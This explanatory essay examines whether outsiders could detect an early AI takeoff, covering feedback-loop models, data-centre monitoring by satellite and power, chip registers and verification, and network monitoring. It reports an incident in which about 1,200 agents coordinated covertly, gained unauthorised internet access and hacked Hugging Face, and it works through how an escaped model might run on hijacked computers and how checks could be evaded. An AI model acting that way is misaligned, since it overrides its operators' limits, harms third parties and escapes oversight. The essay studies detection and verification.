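# Whether outsiders could detect an early AI takeoff, and how that affects disclosure and secrecy

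## What an AI takeoff is and who might notice its early stages

An AI takeoff is a rapid rise in AI capability from roughly human level to far beyond it. The idea is about sixty years old, but it remained a topic for theorists until AI systems began doing much of the work of building AI systems. Most of that work happens inside a few companies, often with models that nobody else can use. If a takeoff began inside one of these companies, outsiders might recognise it months later, or only by its effects. How soon they could know affects what a government could still do about it and what a company could gain by announcing it or keeping it secret.

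"Takeoff" refers to the rise in AI capabilities, whatever its cause. An intelligence explosion is a takeoff caused by feedback, in which AI systems speed up the research that produces better AI systems. The mathematician I. J. Good described it in 1965, in a passage that Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) quotes. He reasoned that a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual activity would also surpass them at designing machines, so "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'". "Unquestionably" was too strong, because an explosion need not follow if each improvement is harder to find than the last, as *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) points out.

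Writers also disagree about how fast an explosion has to be. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) uses the term for an acceleration that squeezes years of progress into months or less. Cunningham and colleagues reserve it for capabilities that reach infinity in finite time. Equations can have this property, but Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, doubts that anyone in the field expects it to happen physically. The looser meaning is more useful for noticing an explosion, because people could observe one of that kind.

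Recursive self-improvement is the most loosely used of these terms. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, noted in July that some writers apply it to any feedback from AI capability to AI development, others only to feedback strong enough for faster-than-exponential growth, and others only to a process with no humans in it. Ord includes even feedback loops whose gains soon taper off. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), a paper on how AI might pass from human-level to superhuman ability, links an explosive transition mainly to systems that improve themselves fully autonomously. A workable definition is AI systems building their own successors, with "full" added, as in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, when they can do the whole job without people.

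A takeoff could in principle start without recursive self-improvement, from a human discovery or a large influx of new chips. Recursive self-improvement could also run for years without an explosion if each round yielded less than the one before. An explosion could happen even while humans still do some of the research. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) presents a model in which progress can accelerate without limit although some research tasks always remain beyond AI.

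### The software feedback loop

The route to an AI takeoff that worries researchers most in the near term is improvement in software alone, through better training algorithms, data and code and more efficient ways of running a finished model, while the stock of chips stays roughly fixed. The September 2026 paper by Chan and colleagues, whose 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, contains the fullest recent account of this route, which is a loop with four steps.

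1. AI systems take on research tasks. They already write most of the code at the companies that build them; Anthropic's figure for May 2026 was over 80% of approved code, against low single digits in January 2025.
2. The research workforce grows. OpenAI's chips can generate about 10 trillion tokens (fragments of text) a day, and a model uses about half a million on a task that would fill a researcher's working day. Dividing one by the other gives some 20 million researcher-equivalents, give or take a factor of ten. Frontier companies employ thousands of people. The estimate assumes that expert-level systems would cost about as much to run as present ones.
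3. This workforce finds software improvements, such as a cheaper way to train a model of given ability, or better training data.
4. The company puts the improved system to work on its own research. This is internal deployment, the use of an AI system inside the company that made it, and it can follow almost immediately. The same chips now supply more researchers, or better ones, and the round starts again.

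None of these steps requires a product launch, a new building or a customer.

Older technologies have also helped improve themselves. For example, better chips power better tools for designing chips. Chan and colleagues think AI is different because it would do more of the work. As AI takes over more research tasks, each software advance speeds up more of the research that leads to the next one.

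Whether the loop gains speed is a separate matter, and some algebra helps. Let *A* stand for the quality of AI software and *E* for the effective amount of research labour. Chan and colleagues borrow an equation from the economics of innovation:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here λ measures how much extra progress comes from extra researchers working at the same time, and β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as the software improves. After full automation the researchers are themselves software, so *E* grows in proportion to *A*. The growth rate of *A* then varies as A^(λ−β), and it rises over time only if λ is larger than β. The ratio r = λ/β is the returns to research effort: roughly, how many times software quality doubles when research effort doubles. (Ord uses the letter r for 1 + λ − β, a different number that happens to have the same threshold.)

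If r is below 1, each doubling of software quality takes longer than the last, and progress fades. If r is exactly 1, each doubling takes the same time. If r is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last. But r cannot stay above 1 forever, because AI progress must eventually reach computational and physical limits.

Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill use historical data to estimate that r is between 1.2 and 1.9 in three subfields of AI research. Chan and colleagues average the underlying estimates to λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, and calculate that each doubling of *A* would multiply the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, so each doubling would take about 76% as long as the one before. A tenfold increase in pace would need about 8.5 doublings. If the first takes 4.5 months, a recent estimate for training efficiency, nine would take about 17 months. With no other bottleneck, AI progress would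 run ten times faster within about a year and a half of full automation, and a year's worth of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

That result is fragile. The 90% intervals around the three estimates of r run from 0.38 to 3.2, and two of the three include values below 1. The data also come from years when computing power grew fast, so some of the progress attributed to software may have come from hardware, which would make the estimates too high. But most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's main training run, which would make them too low.

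Ord and Tadepalli both limit λ to 1 or less because researchers working in parallel duplicate one another's efforts. If λ is 1 and the ratio r stays the same, the same arithmetic gives about 23 months instead of 17. So r determines whether progress accelerates, but how soon it does also depends on λ.

### What could stop it

Chan and colleagues list four frictions that could prevent an explosion. The first is diminishing returns, which r measures. The second is a shortage of computing power for experiments or of data for training. On the limited evidence available, a software-driven explosion is impossible if experiments need proportionally more computing power as the largest training runs grow, and nobody outside the companies knows whether they do. The third is tasks that are hard to automate, which could delay the work around them. The fourth is processes that take time, above all training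 runs, which can last three months or more.

Ord states precisely how this last friction limits growth. If each round of the loop must take at least some minimum time, growth can still be faster than any exponential, but it cannot reach infinity in a finite time, however large the gain in each round. Such a minimum would rule out an explosion as Cunningham and colleagues define it, but not as Chan and colleagues define it.

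Tadepalli raises a different difficulty, which is that the single variable *A* combines two kinds of software improvement. Software can need less compute to run, or it can become able to do new tasks, and he finds that an explosion needs both. If systems become more efficient but no more capable, the tasks that only humans can do hold up progress. Greater capability without greater efficiency spreads the same chips thinly over more tasks. On his central estimates, the efficiency condition barely holds, with a return of 1.07 against a threshold of 1, while the capability condition holds comfortably at 3.45. An explosion occurred in 49% of his simulations. Forethought used a different method and put the odds that software feedback alone would accelerate progress at about 50%. This agreement is not a measurement, since both figures rest on much the same limited evidence from past AI progress.

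### What must be built, and where it runs

A hardware-driven explosion, which works through chips, needs far more construction than a software-driven one. Forethought separates the loops by their delays. In software, the main delay is the roughly three months it takes to train a new leading model, and fine-tuning an existing one takes much less. If AI designs better chips, manufacturers need many months to fit the new technology into their factories and produce a stock of chips. For AI and robots to make more chips than existing factories can, somebody has to build new factories, which takes years.

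The slower loops look more likely to sustain themselves. Forethought roughly estimates a 50% chance of acceleration from software alone, 75% with chip technology added, and 90% with chip production as well, setting aside obstacles such as regulation or war. The slower loops would also involve many more people, including those in the semiconductor industries of Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands. The software loop would probably start first, and outsiders would have the least to observe.

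"Distributed infrastructure" can mean several data centres that a developer owns, in which case the sites are large, few and under its control. It can also mean machines that the developer does not own: rented cloud servers, customers' computers, or computers that AI systems have broken into. The Hugging Face incident of 2026 made the last possibility more realistic. According to Chan and colleagues, OpenAI had set roughly 1,200 agents to complete cybersecurity tests in isolation from one another, but the agents coordinated over a makeshift message board, gained internet access without authorisation and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. This was not a takeoff, but Chan and colleagues warn that more capable systems might keep running outside their operators' infrastructure. The owner of an affected machine could then find out before the developer did.

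### Onset and the early stage

Onset is the point at which AI-driven research begins to raise the pace of AI progress in a way that sustains itself. Most of the difficulty lies in the last few words. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, defines a reproduction number for AI research, much like the one epidemiologists use for an outbreak:

R = χa / σ

In this formula, *a* is how much a gain in AI capability raises later research productivity, χ is the fraction of that gain that reaches the next system after testing, review and training, and σ is how quickly further progress gets harder. When R exceeds 1, gains grow from one generation of models to the next.

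An AI system can cross the threshold into self-amplification without any visible change. In Burtsev's model, the rate of amplification rises smoothly from zero, so a system just past the threshold looks like one in ordinary growth. A company with plenty of chips and staff can also improve its models quickly without reaching the threshold. Burtsev concludes that rapid growth is neither necessary nor sufficient evidence of self-amplification. His model is minimal and its scenarios are illustrations, but this conclusion depends on little more than the existence of a threshold. In the model, self-amplification can end as progress gets harder, so crossing the threshold does not guarantee a takeoff. Improvements that pass between companies can push the whole field past the threshold even when no single company has crossed it.

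Cunningham and colleagues estimated how close AI progress was to self-sustaining acceleration in September 2026. They measured capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a composite of benchmark scores, and calculated that each one-point gain would have to raise AI research productivity by at least 15% for acceleration to sustain itself. They estimated that each point had raised productivity by about 9% since coding agents came into use. They call this a rough calculation, and they think the gain per point has been increasing.

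The early stage is the period around onset when AI measurably speeds up research that people still direct. It can begin well before full automation. In May, METR (2026) criticised an Anthropic risk report for overlooking the chance of a substantial acceleration before that point. Chan and colleagues suggest looking for signs of onset by tracking how much of the research AI does and how fast AI improves, and they want companies to report such figures to governments. They admit that there is still no precise test.

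### Who the outsiders are

An outsider is anyone without access to the developer's internal systems, though outsiders differ in what they can see. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, conceded in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that observers outside the leading companies struggle to gauge how quickly progress is accelerating, because most research happens inside those companies.

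| Outsider | What they can see | What they usually miss |
|---|---|---|
| The public and journalists | Released models, company statements, leaks | Unreleased models and the work those models do |
| Customers and independent testers | How well released models perform, and at what price | How far the best internal model is ahead |
| Rival developers | All of the above, plus what new recruits know and what AI adds to their own research | The other company's current results |
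| Chip suppliers, power utilities and cloud hosts | Orders, electricity use, volumes of traffic | What the chips are computing |
| Investors | Spending and revenue | Research results |
| Regulators | What the law obliges a company to report | Most internal use of AI for research, under present rules |
| Foreign states | Satellite images, intercepted communications, human sources | Enough context to interpret them with confidence |

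At the onset of a takeoff, AI does research and progress speeds up as a result, but hardly any of the observers in the table can see both the cause and the effect. A utility can see that a site is drawing more power but can't tell whether the power is going to research or customer service. A tester can see that a model is better but not what made it better. An embedded evaluator, an independent assessor with continuing, employee-like access to a developer, can in principle connect the two. This evaluator has an insider's view, but the public still depends on what the evaluator is allowed to disclose.

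### Suspicion, detection and proof

An outsider has grounds for suspicion when the facts fit a takeoff but fit ordinary events about as well. If a developer stops hiring researchers while its products improve faster, for example, a takeoff may have begun, or the developer may just be saving money. Detection requires enough separate evidence to make a takeoff more likely than the other explanations. Proof is evidence that a sceptic could check and would have to accept, such as internal records of how much each model contributed to building the next. A government might reasonably take precautions after detection alone, but a rival state deciding whether to trust an agreement would probably want proof.

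An outsider can fail to recognise the onset of a takeoff (a missed detection) or think one has begun when it hasn't (a false alarm). A missed detection could happen to someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models. According to the blogger thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, that person could make a case for a single jump and an otherwise unchanged pace, which the unreleased models rule out. A false alarm can happen even when the data are read correctly. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four capability measures, apparently because of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Someone could have taken this real acceleration as a sign that AI had begun to drive its own development, even though it had another likely explanation.

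Even outsiders who correctly detect a takeoff may do so late. Detection lag is the time between an event and the moment a given outsider learns of it, and it matters more when progress is faster. If AI progressed at ten times today's pace, an outsider with a five-week lag would be behind by about a year of progress at the present rate. A quarterly report could be two and a half years out of date by the same measure.

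### A hard case: the pace doubles

Suppose a company's models improve twice as fast as they used to, mostly because AI helps develop them, and nobody knows whether the pace will rise again. This is plausible, since METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated Anthropic's pace at about double its earlier rate, with wide uncertainty.

The company has a feedback loop, and by Ord's broad definition it has recursive self-improvement, though not the full kind if people still run the research. It does not have an intelligence explosion, because making two years of progress in one year is much slower than making years of progress in months.

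It is harder to tell whether a takeoff has begun, because research could reach the same doubled pace in two different ways. In one, AI tools save researchers time, the savings level off, and the company continues at its new pace. In the other, each model adds more to the research than the last one did. Tadepalli's definition of a software explosion explicitly excludes the first case, since neither a temporary rise in the growth rate nor settling at a constant rate qualifies. But the definition depends on what happens in the long run, which no one can observe today.

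Figures from Chan and colleagues give a rough idea of how much a company could speed up while outsiders wait for more evidence. They are only an illustration, because they assume full automation, which this company lacks. On their explosive path, the pace doubles after about nine months and again in under five more, while on their level path it doubles only once. An outsider who had only perfect measurements of the pace could not tell the two paths apart at the first doubling. A few more months of measurements would distinguish them, but by then a company on the explosive path would be moving at four times its original speed. Real benchmarks are noisy, so the wait would be longer.

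Evidence from inside the company could shorten it. Burtsev's criterion requires estimates, over successive generations of models, of how much each gain adds to later research and how much harder the research is getting. An outsider without those estimates can justifiably claim to have detected a faster pace, and perhaps AI's part in it, but can only suspect that onset has occurred.

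## What buildings, power use and chips can reveal

Outsiders who lack estimates from inside a company have mostly watched its hardware. Big advances in AI have so far needed big buildings, a lot of electricity and large orders of chips, and a company can't easily hide any of these. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, argued that an intelligence explosion might come without such signs. Their argument, which they made in a report for the research organisation Apollo Research, runs roughly as follows:

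1. Outsiders have relied on new hardware and other heavy use of resources to notice major AI developments.
2. An intelligence explosion could come almost entirely from better software, so it would need little new hardware.
3. Improvements to models that a company uses only internally stay hidden from outsiders, unless some rule or agreement brings them to light.
4. So an explosion "may not produce any externally visible warning shots" before the systems are very advanced.

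Stix and colleagues suppose that AI raises a company's yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency from threefold to ninefold. Since nine is three times three, the company would make a threefold gain every six months instead of every year, in principle on the chips it already had.

The conclusion follows if the premises hold, but all three need qualifying. For a start, internal improvements can be visible to outsiders. Employees leak information, AI agents leave traces on other people's networks, and some of what a company learns internally ends up in the models it sells. These routes have their own weaknesses, but an explosion without hardware signs could still produce other signs through them.

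The claim about new hardware is most convincing for research labour. If OpenAI's chips can run about 20 million researcher-equivalents, as Chan and colleagues estimate, an AI workforce of 20,000 would use about 0.1% of that capacity, or 1% if the estimate is ten times too high. Outsiders would not notice such a shift. METR also found that growth in training compute did not drive Anthropic's recent speed-up. The claim is less convincing for experiments, which may need far more computing power than the AI researchers who design them.

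As for watching hardware, outsiders do it well enough to size individual sites, though they miss most of the world's AI chips.

### Measuring a data centre from outside

Epoch AI maintains one of the most detailed public maps of large AI data centres, and its *Methodology* explains how its researchers date and size a site. They first use Sentinel-2 satellite images, which are coarse but free and frequent, to see when builders clear the land, start on the buildings and put the roofs on. They then study the cooling equipment in much sharper images.

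Cooling equipment helps outsiders estimate a site's power use because chips turn almost all their electricity into heat, and a large site needs machinery outdoors or on the roof to remove it. The researchers identify the type of cooling and count the units and the fans on each. A model then estimates the site's power from the number and diameter of the fans and the footprint of each unit, as Jacobs describes in *A new map reveals the true scale of America's AI data center*. The estimate can be wrong by a factor of two because a photograph doesn't show how fast the fans turn.

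Building permits, land-use maps and permits for gas turbines help analysts find a site and check its power supply. At Colossus 2, a SpaceX data centre near Memphis, Tennessee, the developer put turbines across the state border in Mississippi, possibly to get approval faster, and Epoch AI's researchers still found them. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends satellite images as an independent check on public listings of data centres, because the listings vary in completeness and accuracy.

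Even so, the power estimates have wide margins of error. PurePC's *Satelity zdemaskują ukryte fabryki AI*, a Polish article about the map, reports that Epoch AI was 80% confident that a site's true power lay between 66% and 150% of its estimate.

### From megawatts to chips

Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, updated on 6 November, puts the Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle, Indiana, first with about 1,037 megawatts (MW). Colossus 2 follows with 946 MW and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, with 824 MW. For comparison, the city of San Diego uses about 800 MW on average. The data center figures give each site's current capacity in IT power, the power available to computing equipment. They exclude planned extensions and don't measure what a site draws on a given day.

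To convert megawatts into chips, an analyst needs to know how much computing each megawatt supports. Computing is usually measured in H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* defines one H100-equivalent as the peak performance of one Nvidia H100 chip. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha*, an entry for a smaller site in Nebraska, lists 237 MW and 199,000 H100-equivalents, or about 840 per megawatt. At that ratio, New Carlisle's 1,037 MW would support about 870,000. Kiplinger's *Mapping the Mega Data Centers Powering the AI Revolution* gives Epoch AI's own figure as 818,000.

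The crude conversion comes close here, but only because the two sites have similar ratios. Others don't:

| Site | IT power (MW) | H100-equivalents | H100-equivalents per MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle | 1,037 | 818,000 | 790 |
| Colossus 2 | 946 | 1,100,000 | 1,160 |
| Google Omaha | 237 | 199,000 | 840 |
| Huawei Horinger | 170 | 81,000 | 480 |

Colossus 2 has less power than New Carlisle but about a third more computing capacity. An analyst who assumed Colossus 2's ratio of computing capacity to power would estimate that New Carlisle has 1.2 million H100-equivalents, and one who assumed Horinger's ratio would estimate fewer than 500,000. So the type of chip matters about as much as the error in the power estimate, and analysts have to learn the chip type from filings, company statements or knowledge of which chips were on sale at the time.

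The number of H100-equivalents at a site can also differ from its number of physical chips. The Horinger site in Inner Mongolia holds about 112,000 of Huawei's Ascend chips, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates*. Each chip accounts for about 1.5 kilowatts of the site's IT power and has roughly 0.7 times the performance of an H100. In the same log, Epoch AI reports that it had just cut its estimates for the site from 184 to 170 MW and from 89,000 to 81,000 H100-equivalents.

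Errors of this size don't matter when the gap between two sites is large enough. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates that Horinger, one of the largest AI data centres in China, has roughly 7% of Colossus 2's computing capacity. If Horinger were 50% larger than estimated and Colossus 2 a third smaller, Colossus 2 would still have about six times the capacity. A foreign state can use this kind of evidence to rule out the possibility that a known site secretly matches a much larger one.

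The map is growing quickly but still leaves out almost three quarters of the world's AI computing power. In November 2025 it covered 13 American sites, which held about 15% of the total, PurePC reports. (Jacobs gives 15% as the share the map missed, which is hard to reconcile with the later figures.) By July 2026 it covered more than 60 sites, some still under construction, with a combined 12 million H100-equivalents, or about 27% of deployed AI computing power, according to Liang (2026), in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*. Some of the rest may be in smaller sites that nobody is trying to hide, and some projects operate under the names of shell companies or through confidential cloud contracts.

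### Why the total does not show the use

Even a perfect estimate of a site's capacity would not show what its chips were doing. Epoch AI defines an AI data centre as one that may experiment on, train and deploy models, and the same building can be used for all three. A company could move chips from serving customers to running automated researchers without adding any cooling equipment that outsiders could see.

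Outsiders often don't know whose work a site is doing, either. Epoch AI names Google DeepMind as the user of the Omaha site but marks this "speculative", although Google owns the chips. It lists SpaceXAI as the owner of Colossus 1, the predecessor of Colossus 2, but Anthropic as its user, so an analyst who assumed that owners use their own sites would attribute those chips to the wrong developer. Cottier and Bye had to infer the Horinger campus's purpose from company documents, which describe servers designed for training and running large models. They think the campus probably has many different users.

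A power utility has better data than a satellite analyst because it can measure how much electricity a site uses. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) note in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that patterns in power use may let an observer tell AI development from deployment, but they consider the method too coarse to establish compliance by itself. It is also limited as a way to detect a takeoff, because an AI agent doing research is a finished model generating text and code, much like one answering a customer. Even an observer who could perfectly separate training from the running of finished models would group automated researchers with chatbots.

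New construction is also ambiguous, because there is so much of it. According to Epoch AI, the computing capacity of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Even an early takeoff that used more hardware could therefore look like ordinary growth, and an observer who treated every very large new site as a sign of takeoff would have raised the alarm several times already.

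### A subtraction that fails

Suppose an outsider tries to estimate how much computing a company uses for internal research by subtracting public use from total capacity. The figures here are assumed. The outsider estimates total capacity at 100 units, plus or minus 15. From revenue, traffic and a guess at how much computing each request needs, the outsider estimates that public service uses 60 units, plus or minus 18. That leaves 40 units for everything the company does internally. If the two errors are independent, the error on this remainder is the square root of 15² + 18², or about 23, so internal use could plausibly be anywhere between 17 and 63 units.

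In reality, the company uses 30 units for research and 10 for other internal work. Then a software improvement cuts the computing power needed to serve customers by a third, from 60 units to 40. The company gives the spare 20 units to research, which rises to 50. Total internal use rises from 40 to 60, which is still within the outsider's range. The company has built and bought nothing, and its customers get the same service as before, so an outsider who hasn't heard about the improvement will go on estimating 40.

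Repeating the measurement doesn't help much. If the errors are independent each time, the error on the change between two remainders is about 33 units, well above the actual change of 20. Errors that stayed the same from month to month, such as a constant mistake about fan speed, would cancel out. But the error in the estimate of computing per request will change, because software progress keeps lowering the true figure and would lower it faster during a takeoff.

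The error assumed for an outsider's estimate of capacity is also optimistic. Epoch AI's published interval for a single site is much wider, although some errors should cancel when an analyst adds up many sites.

If the company moved chips away from serving customers without making the service cheaper to run, customers might notice higher prices or tighter limits. They would see the same changes if demand had outgrown supply.

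### What the operator's cooperation adds

Baker and colleagues, most of them at the think tank RAND, studied how states could check one another's compliance with rules on large-scale AI projects, meaning those that use thousands of chips for several months. Under their scheme, companies and cloud providers would confidentially declare which large clusters they own and what they run on them. A verifier would then have to confirm that the declared work is genuine and that the declarations omit nothing large.

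A chip register would track where each chip is and who owns it, from the factory to its destruction, and inspectors would check random samples to confirm the records. Tracing the chips already in circulation would be difficult. But a working register would give a far better total than satellites can, because it would also cover sites that no analyst has found.

It would not reveal what the chips were doing. For that, Baker and colleagues propose several kinds of workload check:

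- Sensors measure power use and other physical signals, and the verifier works out whether the declared jobs account for all of it. If the operator is hiding work, the declared jobs will seem oddly slow or use too much power.
- Chips that the verifier trusts rerun random segments of a declared training run, or of a model's ordinary use, and compare the results.
- Devices on the network record a sample of the data passing between servers, which the verifier compares with what the declared jobs should produce.
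- The AI chips themselves sign a record of the code and data behind each result.

Suppose, again with assumed figures, that these checks cut the errors in the subtraction above to 3 units for capacity and 4 for public service. The error on the remainder would fall from 23 to 5, and the error on a change between two measurements to about 7. A rise of 20 units in internal use would then be hard to miss.

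The verifier would still need to know how much of that internal use was AI doing AI research. The declarations could show this, because they would include code and usage data. Chan and colleagues want companies to report how they divide research spending among people, experiments and running AI systems that do research, and they suggest closer oversight of data centres that run automated research. Workload checks could make such reports credible to someone who doesn't trust the company.

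No government could set up the whole system today. Baker and colleagues say that nobody has yet built or stress-tested many of the necessary technologies, and that without much more research, operators could probably get around the technical checks. Records signed by the chips would give the most detail, but chip security has a poor history. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke a certified Intel security module. If existing chips proved too insecure, replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Separate sensors would avoid that expense, but precise measurements might require making and installing one for every chip, or millions in total. One per server rack would be cheaper but less accurate. Whistleblower schemes and interviews with staff could start sooner.

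Small errors could also become more serious over time. Baker and colleagues think external sensors suit situations where a small undeclared share of computing does little harm, and they note that this share becomes more dangerous as algorithms improve. A software-driven explosion would speed up that improvement. If 5% of a company's capacity escaped the checks and the efficiency of its software doubled four times, the hidden 5% could do as much as 80% of the original capacity could before.

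Cooperation would not necessarily inform the public. The scheme protects trade secrets by letting very little information leave the secure equipment, perhaps only a pass or fail result. Even a list of sites is sensitive, because a rival state could use it to choose targets for sabotage. Baker and colleagues point out, however, that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were.

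### If experiments need more and more computing

An intelligence explosion may require a lot of new hardware. AI researchers use computing power to test their ideas. If progress required ever larger tests, a company with millions of automated researchers and a fixed stock of chips would soon have researchers waiting for chips to run their tests. The company would need more chips to keep accelerating, which would again give outsiders something to look for.

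Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, turned this into a question about substitution, namely how far extra thinking can replace extra experiments. Their model of software progress is:

dA/dt = θ × A^φ × F(K, L)^λ

*A* and λ mean the same as in Chan and colleagues' equation, and φ corresponds to their 1 − β. *K* is computing power for research, *L* is the combined research labour of people and AI, and θ is a constant. The function F combines computing and labour into a single measure of research effort. It depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one can replace the other.

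If σ is above 1, researchers can make up for scarce computing, for example by designing better experiments. An explosion then requires φ + λ > 1, the familiar condition that r exceeds 1. If σ is below 1, labour is a poor substitute for computing, and adding more of it to a fixed stock of chips helps less and less. An explosion would then require progress to accelerate even with a constant number of human researchers (φ > 1), which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

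In a hypothetical case where σ = 0.5 and computing (*K*) and labour (*L*) have equal weight, research effort is 1 / (0.5/*K* + 0.5/*L*). It equals 1 when the company starts with one unit of each. If *K* stays at 1, research effort stays below 2 however many AI researchers the company adds. The company could nearly double its research effort without buying a chip, and so could speed up noticeably, but it could not keep accelerating.

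Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, a period when computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. In their first version of the model, a 1% rise in wages relative to the price of computing went with about 2.6% more research computing per employee. This gives σ = 2.58, so thinking can replace computing fairly easily.

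Their second version counts experiments near the scale of a leading model, assuming that bigger models need bigger tests. Training runs grew so fast that each such experiment became more expensive relative to wages, even as computing got cheaper. In this version, the estimate of σ is −0.10. The theory doesn't allow a negative value, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

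Neither result deserves much confidence. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing, so they took a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on it as on training in 2024 and applied that ratio to every company and year. In the second version, this in effect assumes that the number of large experiments never changed, and they admit that the estimate could be badly wrong as a result. The first version has somewhat better data, but if it were correct, allowing for the size of training runs should not have changed σ, and σ changed a great deal.

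The bottleneck could also ease without new chips. Researchers already use much smaller models to predict how large ones will behave, as Chan and colleagues point out. If a test at a thousandth of full scale is informative enough, a company can run a thousand of them with the computing power needed for one full-scale test. In Whitfill and Wu's model, a fixed saving like this doesn't affect whether an intelligence explosion is possible. It would matter if AI systems kept getting better at learning from small tests, because the number of useful experiments would then keep growing on the same hardware.

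Forecasts of an explosion have often left out limits on computing. Tadepalli doesn't model shortages of computing for experiments or training, so all the explosions in his simulations depend on the assumption that neither shortage gets in the way. Cunningham and colleagues treat computing for experiments, for training and for running AI researchers as separate possible bottlenecks. A company could relieve any of these by adding computing capacity or by moving chips from other work, and outsiders would struggle to see chips being moved.

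If AI progress requires large experiments, a company's total hardware limits how long an intelligence explosion there could last. An outsider could then rule out a long explosion by confirming that the company's capacity had stayed flat and that few chips had moved from serving customers to research. If thinking can replace experiments, a long explosion could happen even with flat capacity. Frontier companies are expanding rapidly, so an outsider would usually have to judge whether the growth was fast enough to sustain an explosion, and would need the company's own figures on experiments to do so.

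Very large training runs would be easier to anticipate. When Epoch AI launched its map, it calculated that the largest run could use around 2.5 million H100-equivalents within two years if the trend continued. That is more than twice the present capacity of Colossus 2, so a developer would need either a much larger site or several of today's largest working together. Colossus 2 was due to take twelve months from the start of construction to full operation. Outsiders could watch a larger site being built for much of a year, though they couldn't tell from the building whether people or AI systems had designed the model to be trained there.

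## What network monitoring can reveal when work is spread over many computers

AI work can be spread over computers in many places. A developer can rent servers from many cloud companies, and an AI system that escaped its developer's control might run on machines without their owners' consent. Satellite images don't help in either case, because no single site stands out. But the operators of these machines and the networks between them keep records that could reveal the work.

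### What each observer can see

A cloud provider knows who is paying, which chips the customer has rented, how busy the chips are and how much data goes in and out. It usually doesn't know what the customer's programs are doing, because contracts and encryption keep that private. A network operator can record which addresses exchange data, when and how much. It can't read most of the data, which is encrypted, and it never sees the traffic between chips inside one building. The owner of a machine can inspect every running program, file and log, but only on that machine.

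Suppose a company runs 20,000 AI researchers on 1,000 rented servers, 100 from each of ten cloud providers. Each provider would see a medium-sized customer whose chips are busy day and night, just as a chatbot company's would be. If the ten providers pooled their records, they could discover that one customer had 1,000 servers, but they still wouldn't know what the servers were for.

The network operators would have even less evidence. If each AI researcher produces half a million tokens a day, as Chan and colleagues estimate, it writes about 2 megabytes of text. All 20,000 together would write 40 gigabytes a day, an average of under 4 megabits a second, which is about what one household uses to stream a film in high definition. Experiments could move far more data, but the researchers' own reading and writing would be too small to notice in ordinary traffic.

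### How bandwidth and delay limit dispersed work

Moving the model itself is more conspicuous. A model with a trillion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), stored at one byte each, is a file of 8 trillion bits. A home connection that uploads 20 megabits a second would take about 4.6 days to send it, which would give the owner time to notice. A data-centre link of 100 gigabits a second would take 80 seconds, so staff would have little time to notice the transfer, and it might look like a backup.

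Where a copy of an AI model can run depends on memory. A server with eight recent AI chips has about a terabyte of memory, so a copy that reaches one can work at full speed. A home computer has far less, so many of them would have to share the model, each doing part of the calculation and passing the result on.

Delay then becomes the main problem. Suppose 100 home computers each hold a hundredth of the model, and each handover takes 50 milliseconds. Each token has to pass through all 100 machines, which takes 5 seconds, so a sentence of 25 tokens would take about two minutes. *14.1 Would we know if AGI is already born?*, a newsletter essay by silverjaanus, is more pessimistic and estimates hours per sentence. Even two minutes would be crippling for research, because half a million tokens, the equivalent of one researcher's working day, would take 29 days if written one after another.

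However, the group of computers could work on many answers at once. With 100 in progress, it would produce 20 tokens a second, so a million hijacked computers in 10,000 such groups would produce about 17 billion tokens a day. That is under 0.2% of what OpenAI's chips can generate, but by the same arithmetic it equals the output of about 35,000 researchers, though each would work extremely slowly. The estimate is generous because it assumes that home computers stay switched on, never drop a connection and run nothing else. The researchers would also have no large cluster on which to test their ideas.

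The devices would also be hard to overlook. silverjaanus points out that they would get hot and slow, and people would start asking why. When Google's Chrome browser downloaded a 4-gigabyte AI model to users' computers without telling them, somebody analysed it and published the findings.

A smaller model avoids much of this. The same essay mentions a calculation from early 2026 that a model can be shrunk up to a hundredfold. At that size, the trillion-parameter model would take 67 minutes to upload from the home connection and could run on a single good home computer. But it would lose most of its general knowledge, and it is doubtful whether it could still do useful AI research.

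An AI system can also act on distant machines by sending them commands, which use very little bandwidth, while the model stays on its developer's chips. The agents in the 2026 incidents worked this way, so limits on copying or dividing a model did not restrain them.

### How far training over the internet can scale

Training is harder to spread out than running a finished model. In the usual method, each group of chips trains its own copy of the model on a share of the data. After every step, the groups exchange corrections about as large as the model. At the speed of the home connection above, one exchange for a trillion-parameter model would take more than four days, and a large training run has many thousands of steps.

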